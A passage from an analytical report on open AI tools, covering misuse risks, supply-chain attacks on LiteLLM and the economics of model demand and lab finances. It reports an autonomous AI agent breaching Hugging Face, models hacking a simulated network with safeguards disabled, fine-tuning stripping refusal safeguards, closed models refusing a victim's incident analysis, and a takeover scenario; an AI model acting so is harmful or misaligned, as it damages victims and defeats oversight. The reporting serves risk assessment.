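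Chan and colleagues define risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and discuss only hazard, which is how severe and common the sources of harm are. Some people would like to carry out an attack but don't, because it is too difficult or risky for what they expect to gain. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the expected gain, but a model that can coach attackers through the difficult steps makes an attack easier, so some of these people go ahead. Police and governments can also use cheap fine-tuning to watch for attackers or stop them, which makes attacks harder or riskier. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on balance, attackers face less difficulty and risk. They argue this without measuring it, and the size of the effect depends on how many people are close to finding an attack worthwhile, which nobody knows.

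Their second worry is that people can share the cost of making capable models, by training one across many scattered computers or by merging models that different people have fine-tuned. More models would then need testing for dangerous abilities, and regulators could not easily make the anonymous developers of some of them pay for the tests.

Chan and colleagues accept that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with their main example, a chemical attack, and that better defences might reduce the total damage even if attacks became more frequent. They also see benefits for researchers with little money, who can study how models fail, and for communities, which can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

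Models that run on cheap hardware similarly increase the number of people who could misuse them. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used public leaderboard results to calculate each model's average score on six tests of reasoning and knowledge, for more than 5,000 open-weight models. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory. A model a tenth of the size needs 14, which fits on a good laptop.

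Puri, a researcher at RAND, then estimated how much computing a criminal would need for various campaigns, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. For each estimate, Puri took a real case, such as the automated posts about Brexit, and broke it into pieces of text, images or audio for a model to generate. Puri measured how much computing models with under 30 billion parameters used for each piece, and ran many simulations to allow for uncertain details of the cases. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer could handle most of the campaigns. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing than even the highest estimates required.

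Ordinary research and business uses of AI needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a computing limit low enough to stop the criminals would also stop the researchers. The study's weakness is that it measures only whether a criminal could generate the material, not whether the campaign would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models this small are good enough, and that high test scores don't always mean a model is useful. A fraudster also needs bank accounts and people to fool, which the models don't supply. The results are more relevant to serving engines than to gateway libraries.

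The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a developer can't monitor or cut off someone who has downloaded a model, so the only safeguards left are those inside the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Chan and colleagues note that fine-tuning can easily remove these safeguards.

### Free attack frameworks in 2026

Since September 2026 the NCSC has seen a clear rise in attacks that use AI agents. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, it blames what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which direct groups of AI agents to probe computer systems for weaknesses. Most began as legitimate tools for organisations to test their own defences. Attackers often pair them with cheap open models or access to closed models from illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic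 Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The firm Infrawatch tracked 8,105 machines running such frameworks, though some of their operators may be honest testers.

These cases are more direct evidence about open tools than Puri's simulations, because the frameworks are open tools. Earlier evidence about misuse mostly concerned models. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the rise came in the same year as the release of free frameworks such as Artex and Cairn. Open models also improved a lot that year, so it isn't possible to tell from the timing how much of the increase came from the frameworks and how much from the models. Stolen logins may help the resellers, and the LiteLLM thief was evidently interested in access to AI models, but nobody has shown a connection.

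The NCSC found that the attackers looked for default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, and did not use new vulnerabilities or known ones that organisations had failed to patch. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. Some attacks broke into organisations' systems or put services out of action. The NCSC recommends taking services off the public internet where possible, limiting repeated requests and keeping thorough logs. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

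If that is right, free frameworks mostly increase the harm that carelessness does. An organisation with sound basic security is little worse off, but one with a leaked password is much more likely to be harmed by the leak. Careless organisations are common, though, and the inexperienced firms that open tools bring into AI are likely to be among them.

The NCSC's reassurance may also not hold for long. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had asked models to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned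 that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. If open models stay three to nine months behind closed ones, the range of Lambert's estimates, criminals could have models with similar abilities and no safeguards during 2027.

Closed models have not kept criminals out either, though Anthropic could at least cut off the ones it found. It analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

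### The defenders' case for open tools

Defenders of open software argue that anyone can examine public code and fix it. The LiteLLM attacks partly support this. An outsider found the first one, users sent PyPI 13 reports about it, and several security firms published analyses of the second within days. The 87 security advisories from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers may also show that people are looking for flaws. But in October the attacker altered the release process, so a user who read only the public source code could have missed the malware in the packaged version.

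Attackers can read public code just as defenders can. For this reason, the NCSC expects people to use frontier AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Whether that helps or harms depends on who searches first and how quickly the maintainers respond. A small project with one unpaid maintainer could be too slow to fix its flaws before attackers exploit them.

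Shared tools also spread safeguards. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched whatever version was newest. This is why the malware spread so quickly, but a security fix or a safer default setting could also reach the same users within hours. If the thousands of firms using LiteLLM had each written their own gateway, each would have to fix its own mistakes.

Defenders sometimes need open models too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, by uploading a dataset that ran code on the company's servers. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that commercial frontier models refused some of the requests because the records contained real attack commands.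 The company did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and advised others to prepare the same set-up. The closed models' safeguards had hindered the victim's response to an attack carried out by an unidentified model.

Some open tools are made for safety work, such as Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models published by the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a method of scoring, and can then run the same test on models from many companies. Inspect therefore has some of the functions of a gateway library, and makes it easier for outsiders to check a lab's claims about its models.

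A safety purpose doesn't guarantee a safe tool, though, since Artex and the similar frameworks also began as tools for testing. But attack frameworks are much easier to turn against strangers than Inspect, partly because a successful run can give the user access to someone else's computer rather than a score.

### Whether incidents lead to precautions

These incidents might do less harm over time if each one made the next less likely. After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's recommended publishing method, which replaces long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly. PyPI also urged developers to use cooldowns, which make an installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions in both March and October, since PyPI removed them within three hours.

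Cooldowns delay security fixes unless a firm exempts them, as some update tools do automatically, and Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Cooldowns also rely on somebody else finding the malware during the waiting period. In March, people discovered the malware because computers crashed, and fewer would have crashed if everyone had been waiting.

The download figures suggest that users may have become more careful. In March, PyPI put LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions had about 780 a minute, or 46% of that. In October, the security firm Socket estimated the normal rate at about 23 million a week, or nearly 2,300 a minute. Wiz counted 49,000 downloads in 104 minutes, which is about 470 a minute, or 21% of the normal rate. The drop is consistent with more firms keeping to a fixed version or waiting before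 they update. But the two counts come from different organisations, and downloads vary with the time of day. The method of counting also makes a large difference, since Hnyk's count for March would give 60% instead of 46%.

LiteLLM itself could have learned more from the first attack. It exposed the master key about two months after that attack showed what a leaked token could do, and left the key working for another five months. The new publishing method protected the step that the first attacker abused, but the second attacker bypassed it.

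The wider evidence is also mixed. The techUK summary reports that certifications under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20% in a year. Yet most successful attacks still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak passwords or tricking people. Haigh acknowledged that none of his December advice was new.

Scott Alexander is more confident that governments will respond. On Astral Codex Ten he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily acts, or overreacts, after the first one. He expects that criminals using open-weight models will cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then ban the models long before hacking could make the internet unusable. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning. His main reservation is that AI might improve so fast that a very large bioterrorist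 attack becomes possible before any small one occurs.

His argument concerns damage large enough to alarm a government. The attacks on LiteLLM, Tensorlake and Microsoft's framework spread smaller losses across many firms, and a ban on open weights would not have prevented those attacks. Users did not abandon LiteLLM either. It averaged about 23 million downloads a week over the thirty days to mid-November, a period that included the second attack. This matched Socket's estimate from October.

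## Does cheaper, interchangeable AI reduce demand for the most capable models?

Firms kept installing LiteLLM after two attacks in one year, so gateway software will probably stay in wide use. Its effect on AI labs depends on what those firms buy through it. Dukakis's plan to cut the labs' profits works only if easy switching takes money away from the best models, while the argument that open tools increase investment holds only if total spending on AI grows. Since 2025 economists have had market data to test both ideas. The data cover models rather than tools, but almost all of them come from hosted gateways, whose customers can already switch models as easily as they could with a gateway library. Their behaviour is therefore some evidence of such a library's effect.

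### Diversion, expansion and elasticity

An insurer that pays a frontier lab to read its claims letters might use a gateway library to send the simple ones to an open-weight model for, say, a tenth of the price. This is diversion, because the open model takes use from a rival. The insurer may also use the cheap model to read old files that it would never have paid a frontier lab to read. This is market expansion, because the use is new. Economists describe the balance with a diversion ratio, the share of a product's new use that comes from a particular rival. If the open model gains a million tokens a day and 300,000 of them used to go to the frontier lab, the diversion ratio is 30%.

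Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price. It is normally negative, since people buy more when prices fall, but it is simpler to leave out the minus sign. Suppose that the elasticity is a constant, ε. If sellers multiply the price by k, buyers multiply their use by k^(−ε). Spending is price times use, so it changes by a factor of

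k^(1 − ε).

A price cut raises total spending if the price elasticity of demand is above one, which is known as the rebound effect or Jevons paradox, and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. With an elasticity of 1.05, a 10% price cut raises use by 11.7% and spending by about 0.5%. If use rises by only 0.6%, spending falls by about 9.5%. Researchers have published estimates close to each of these cases, using data from the same gateway, OpenRouter.

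### Which new models take customers from others

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 to see whether new models drew use away from existing ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model well short of the frontier, soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost use when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, also grew quickly without visible losses elsewhere, though Google was then offering it free with usage limits.

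Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) extended this work to the end of 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that Claude 3.7's gains were nearly matched by Claude 3.5's losses. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced Claude 3.7 in much the same way, though many customers kept the older model. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, which took a huge share of OpenRouter usage within a week while Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its previous trend. On Azure, by contrast, the share of firms using the two most popular models dropped steeply as soon as GPT-4o appeared in May 2024.

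Apart from the Azure case, buyers of a leading model tend to move to the same lab's next one, while cheap models are mostly used for new work. If that were generally true, cheaper AI would barely reduce demand for the most capable models. But a before-and-after comparison has no control group, and use of OpenRouter was growing so fast that a small loss would be hard to see. Total use stayed close to its trend when major models were released, except after Grok Code Fast 1, which a popular coding app offered for free.

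New use on OpenRouter may also be diverted from elsewhere. A developer who stops paying OpenAI directly and tries Gemini through OpenRouter looks like new demand, although OpenAI has lost a customer. Fradkin states the strong assumption that a release draws nobody onto or off the platform. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) puts OpenRouter at about 2% of global AI use, so most such customers would come from the other 98%. Demirer and Fradkin's comparisons also cover only about 20 days on each side of a release, which is too short for a firm to move a workflow tuned to one model.

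### How much buyers respond to price

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and its investor a16z, gives the lowest estimate of price sensitivity. Across models, a 10% lower average price paid is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more total use.

They did not try to show that price causes the difference, and the figure is a poor guide to the effect of a price cut. In their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much as a small Qwen model but had roughly 9,000 times as much use, because it was a far better model. Better models cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the effects of price and quality, which largely cancel.

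Demirer and colleagues removed differences in quality by comparing sellers of the same model. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, so several hosts sell access to identical weights at different prices, which they change often. The data had 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day. The estimated price elasticity was 0.55 when they ignored differences between models, 1.08 when they controlled for each model's quality, and 1.11 when they also controlled for differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity.

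This figure errs in the other direction, overstating how much the whole market responds to price, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model who were already buying. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller, and they think a rebound effect is unlikely in the short run. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the response may reflect the software's choices rather than customers'. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a 10% price cut could change spending by anything from a 3% fall to a 6% rise.

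The method can't be applied to closed models, because their sellers nearly all charge the same price. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, includes them by grouping each company's models into flagship, balanced and value ranges and tracking the average price of each range for 27 weeks, up to February 2026. Labs rarely change a model's price after launch, but a range's average price can move when a new model joins it or when customers switch between its models.

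Lisk had to assume how much relevant AI use takes place outside OpenRouter. The main estimate, 0.78, assumes there is as much outside as inside. Assuming half as much raises the estimate to 1.10, which means a price cut would increase spending instead of reducing it.

| What the researchers compared | Elasticity | Use after a 10% price cut | Spending after a 10% price cut | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
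| Different models | about 0.06 | +0.6% | −9.5% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Different open models and their hosts | 0.55 | +6.0% | −4.6% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Companies' model ranges, with a half of all use assumed to be outside OpenRouter | 0.78 | +8.6% | −2.3% | Lisk |
| Companies' model ranges, with a third assumed to be outside | 1.10 | +12.3% | +1.1% | Lisk |
| Hosts of the same open model | 1.11 | +12.4% | +1.2% | Demirer and colleagues |

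A lab that faced an elasticity of 0.78 could raise its price, earn more from fewer customers, and spend less on computing. Lisk suggests that labs keep prices low to win users while the market is young. The estimate may also be too low.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher figure of 1.42, but the figure comes from a simulated market in which the price suddenly halves. It reflects the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real buyers.

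### The long run, when buyers trade up

All of these estimates cover responses over days or months. A company might take a year to decide that cheap AI makes a new product worthwhile, and Demirer and colleagues say their results do not rule out a rebound over such periods. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains how a rebound can happen. A firm adopts a use of AI only when it costs less than it is worth to the firm, so a falling price keeps bringing in uses that were not worth paying for before. Agents are especially likely to be adopted late because they need so many tokens.

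In two years, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed at around $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. They were buying better models. On an index that combines eight benchmarks, the typical token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. According to the later journal version of the study, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". Its abstract, reprinted by the journal's managing editor in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026), still puts open models at about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones but drops the working paper's mention of an elasticity.

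Frontier labs benefit when users switch to more capable models, but only to a point. At the end of 2025 the best available model scored over 0.7, but nine-tenths of the tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Needs also varied by task, with programmers using models that averaged 0.51 and people translating text using models that averaged 0.32. Users whose model is good enough for translation will not switch to a more capable one, however cheap it becomes.

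### Why an elasticity does not give the loss to frontier labs

Suppose the hosts of an open model sell a billion tokens a day at 50 cents per million, while a frontier lab sells 200 million a day at $5 per million. The hosts cut their price by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.05, use of the open model grows by 117 million tokens a day, and spending on it rises from $500 to $503 a day. The effect on the frontier lab, which was earning $1,000 a day, depends on where the 117 million tokens came from.

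| Share of the new use that came from the frontier model | Frontier revenue lost per day | As a share of frontier revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| 2% | $12 | 1.2% |
| 20% | $117 | 12% |
| 50% | $292 | 29% |

The open model's elasticity is the same in every row. In the last row, total spending on AI falls by $289 a day, even though the elasticity is above one and spending on the open model rises. An elasticity for the whole market would not show whether demand for the most capable models falls either, because total spending can grow while the most expensive models lose business to cheaper ones.

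Lisk has the best estimate of how much cheaper open models reduce use of closed ones, and the effect is small. When the price of one product falls by 10%, use of a rival in the same group, open or closed, falls by an average of about 1.3%. Use of a product in the other group falls by less than 0.1%. In the example, the frontier lab would lose about 90 cents a day. The effect stays larger within a group than between groups under different assumptions about the size of the market, though these assumptions change the estimated elasticity a great deal. But Lisk's method divides the products into open and closed from the start, and the data end in February 2026, before open models accounted for most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

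A lab can also lose revenue without losing any customers. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. Open models cut the lab's revenue in the same way in Jessica Taylor's model. If a lab cuts its own price by 10% for this reason, it loses 2.3% of its revenue if the elasticity of demand for its models is 0.78, and 9.5% if it is 0.06. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper versions of their flagship models in September 2026, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Financial Times story. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the price pressure comes from open models and how much from closed rivals.

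### Savings that buyers did not take

On these figures, buyers in 2025 seem to have been very loyal to closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, the source of Nagle's price-gap figures, Nagle and Yue (2025) measured how much this loyalty cost buyers. Closed models dominated OpenRouter from May to September 2025 despite their much higher prices, and quality explains little of this. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, and the time they took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. When Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and benchmark scores, the open ones were used 63% to 88% less.

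Some closed models were both less capable and more expensive than an open rival. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on the science test and by 52% to 46% on a coding test, at 18 cents per million tokens against $2. GPT-4.1 was still used far more. In a simulation by Nagle and Yue, moving everyone who used such a closed model to a better and cheaper open one cut average prices by about 70%. They put the whole market for model access at $35.1 billion in 2025, so the same cut across that market would have saved buyers $24.8 billion. They also give a range of $20 billion to $48 billion, depending on the size of the market and how replacements are chosen.

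The labs would lose more than buyers would save, because a customer who leaves GPT-4.1 for the Qwen model saves $1.82 per million tokens while OpenAI loses the full $2. But much of that loss would fall on models that were no longer the best. The simulation never counts a closed model as a bad buy if it outperforms every open one, whatever it costs. The bad buys included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as well as the more capable Claude Sonnet 4. So the $24.8 billion is better evidence of how much closed labs earn from customers who could leave than of demand for the most capable model at any moment.

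Nagle and Yue also estimated that spending on OpenRouter would have been 1% to 3.5% higher if open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Open models took about 4% of the revenue at the time, so adding the two, closed labs could have gained at most roughly 5% to 8% of their revenue. The true gain would have been smaller, since some users would have done without AI at the higher price.

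Nagle and Yue could not determine why buyers stayed with closed models. They suggest trust in familiar brands, reluctance to use foreign models and the cost of switching. Benchmarks may also miss something that matters for a buyer's task. But Nagle and Yue's data come from a platform where changing the model in a request is already trivial, so a gateway library would not have removed whatever held these buyers back. This is a serious problem for the part of Dukakis's plan that relies on such a library.

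Customer retention offers a partial explanation. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a much higher proportion than among those who started later. They suggest that firms stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build their systems around it. If this is right, a developer that is first to offer a new capability gains customers who stay after cheaper models catch up. On Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their use to a single model. These firms seem to have been testing alternatives more than dividing their work among models.

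### Sending easy requests to cheaper models

A firm can divide its work among models using a router, software that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it and keeps the frontier model for hard ones. Routers threaten frontier revenue more directly than gateway libraries do, because a router chooses a model for every request, whereas someone using a library has to decide to switch.

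Executives who use such tools say they can cut the cost of some AI-assisted work by up to 95%, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese open-weight family. These are satisfied customers' best results, reported without any measure of how much quality they lost.

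The loss of quality can easily outweigh the savings. Suppose a firm has 1,000 requests, which cost 2 cents each on a frontier model and 0.2 cents on a cheap one. Sending everything to the frontier model costs $20. If a router sends 80% of the requests to the cheap model, the bill falls to $5.60, a saving of $14.40, or 72%. If the cheap model fails on 2% of its requests that the frontier model would have handled correctly, that is 16 failures, so the router saves money only if each failure costs the firm less than 90 cents. A poor film recommendation probably costs less than that, but a wrong entry in a medical record costs much more, as would ten minutes of an employee's time to fix it.

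This helps explain why prices stay high for some kinds of work. It also shows why the testing tools Dukakis proposed are valuable. A firm that can detect the 16 failures and send those requests to the frontier model keeps most of the savings and loses little quality.

In the example, the router cuts the frontier lab's revenue from this customer by 80%, so the firm would have to make five times as many requests to restore it. Growth on that scale does occur. The dating app Tinder expected in January 2026 to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, and by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times story. But that growth also led Tinder to economise. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise, and the company began sending some users' requests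 to open-weight models. He thinks today's frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. For those tasks, Tinder would gain little from a better frontier model and much more from a cheaper model that matches today's.

### The move to open models in 2026

The loyalty seen in 2025 did not last. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 (Infostart) to more than half in August 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put their share on OpenRouter at 69% in late August, counting only the models that the platform names. That is somewhat higher than Walker's 60% for the autumn.

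Both gateways had offered easy switching all along, so that alone cannot explain the change. The open models had become much better, and firms had started to worry about their bills. The gateways probably let buyers move quickly once they wanted to. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel rose from under 1% to 17% in a single month, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026). This suggests that gateway software speeds up the move to a good cheap model once one exists but does little to cause it.

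Spending on closed models nevertheless kept growing, at least until July. Tokens on the gateway rose by 20% in May and 29% in June, while spending rose by 43% and 27%, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) reports that spending rose by 37% in July while the average price per token fell by 13.6%, so tokens rose by about 59%. By July, tokens had grown to about two and a half times their April level. Open models' share of them rose from 11% to 36% over the same period, but the number of closed tokens still grew by more than 75%. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% in June to 65% in July, so its revenue on the gateway grew by about 46% in a month, while its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as the other labs' tokens.

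The outcome in August and September is less clear. Open models' share of spending rose from 8.6% in July to about 23% in September, according to figures from Vercel and Banyan Hill's newsletter. Total spending on the gateway would have had to grow by about 19% over that period for closed labs to earn as much there in September as in July. Spending had grown much faster than that in the previous months, but growth may have slowed.

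These monthly figures don't give a consistent price elasticity. In May the average price rose by almost 20% and so did use. In July the price fell and use rose by more than half. The average price depends on which models customers choose, so it can fall without any seller cutting a price. Some of the growth in use also comes from firms that had been buying the same models elsewhere before they joined the gateway.

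Most large companies outside the gateways are moving more slowly. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported in August 2026 that open-weight models were still far from the norm in big firms, and that PwC's chief AI engineer did not see clients using them at scale. The telephone company AT&T is an exception. It handles about 45 billion tokens a day, runs roughly 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. It fine-tunes the models on its own data, and says that they then match or beat closed models on the tasks in question. This is some of the best evidence that open tools themselves contribute to diversion, because AT&T's approach depends on software for adapting models. Companies also have motives other than price. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built its staff chatbot on open-weight models and never puts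 customers' data into outside closed ones.

These moves often come late in a project. The State of AI describes a cycle in which companies use the best models to find out whether an idea works, then hand the proven job to a cheap open model. On this account, diversion and expansion are parts of the same process, and demand for the most capable models depends on the supply of new ideas. Suppose a firm starts ten AI projects a month and each spends six months on a frontier model before moving to a cheap one. At any time, 60 projects are on frontier models. If open tools let projects move after three months, the number falls to 30. If the same tools also lead the firm to start 20 projects a month, it returns to 60. A gateway library probably both shortens the time projects spend on frontier models and increases the number of projects, but no study has measured either effect.

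Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the net effect on one lab that sells mostly expensive models. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Growth slowed as open models were taking over most of the tokens on the gateways, but it would probably have slowed anyway for a company of that size. The total also includes Anthropic's cheaper models and subscriptions, so it doesn't show how much came from its most capable model.

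## Do lower profits slow the training of frontier models?

Anthropic's revenue kept rising, but Dukakis's plan depends on whether training slows. It works only if a lab that earns less also spends less on training, and if spending less delays stronger models. The first step can fail because labs have several sources of money, and the second because money is only one of the things that make models better.

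### Who pays for frontier training

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that, despite $17 billion in revenue, the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but most of that came from non-cash changes in the recorded value of convertible notes and similar contracts. The operating loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

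Customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its computing bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly bill, which covers both serving customers and doing research, is a little under 60% of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. In five years it had used only about $10 billion of outside money, roughly what it now spends on computing in a quarter.

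This reserve can keep lower profits from slowing training for some time. If Anthropic had charged 10% less in the third quarter and usage had not risen, its operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion. The reserve could cover losses of that size for more than 14 years.

A halt in growth would hurt a lab with large fixed commitments much sooner, and much more, than slightly lower prices would. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warns investors that its income depends on use while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default.

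The commitments also make the short-run effect of losing customers different from the long-run effect. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when a customer moves to an open model, the chips that served the customer are already paid for. Anthropic can sell that capacity to someone else or use it for research. In the third quarter, however, demand exceeded its capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its usual price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company may be unable to train competitive models if it fails to divide its computing well among its workloads.

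Free tools that bring in customers could therefore slow a lab's research for a year, because serving those customers takes chips, and speed it up later, because the revenue pays for more chips. Tools that send easy requests to open models could do the reverse, freeing chips for research at first but leaving the lab less money to buy more. Nobody has measured either effect, but the chip shortage behind them may last. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

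Investors respond to the profits they expect, which may be years away, and their response affects a lab only when it next sells shares. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic that was meant to pay for research and infrastructure. Shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation for the company in mid-August 2026 and about $1.5 trillion by late October, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Selling 5% of the company would raise $100 billion at the higher valuation and $75 billion at the lower. Shareholders who think the company spends too much can sell their shares but can't easily stop the spending, because a company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

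Suppliers provide a kind of credit. About $161 billion of Anthropic's commitments are for equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, and a lease resembles a loan because the payments are due even if business is poor. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, so they have reasons to be patient with it. But these ties could also spread one company's failure to the others. The International Monetary Fund fears that disappointing AI profits would lower share prices, make debts harder to repay and leave companies without revenue they had been promised.

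Google and Meta can pay for frontier models out of advertising revenue, which a gateway library doesn't affect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies owned about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though much of it was used to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Lower margins on AI models would thus put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic and have little effect on their richest rivals.

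Even the richest firms are approaching the limit of what they can fund from their own profits. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that capital spending by the big cloud companies was growing by about 70% a year and taking most of their operating profit, and that total AI investment was nearing an annual rate of $1 trillion. Google and Meta are now looking for outside capital too. As they come to depend on it, investors' doubts about AI will affect them more than in 2025.

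### Why pressure from rivals can increase research

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, trace one side to Joseph Schumpeter and Paul Romer, who held that a firm needs enough control over an invention to recoup its research costs. The other side argues that giving up control lets many users experiment, and their discoveries speed up progress.

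Third, a firm may innovate to escape competition. Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues found evidence for this in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). They compared British industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring competition by firms' profit margins and innovation by their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

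Their explanation is that competition affects firms differently depending on whether they are level with their rivals. When two firms have equally good products, competition cuts the profit each makes if neither gets ahead, so getting ahead is worth more. A firm that is behind has less to gain from catching up, because competition would then take most of the profit.

The earlier example of two labs with a million customers each shows both effects. Without the gateway library, a customer who left a lab lost the equivalent of $2 a day.

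| | Gain from upgrading when the rival doesn't | Gain from upgrading when the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Without the library | $12 million a day | $2 million a day |
| With the library | $14 million a day | nothing |

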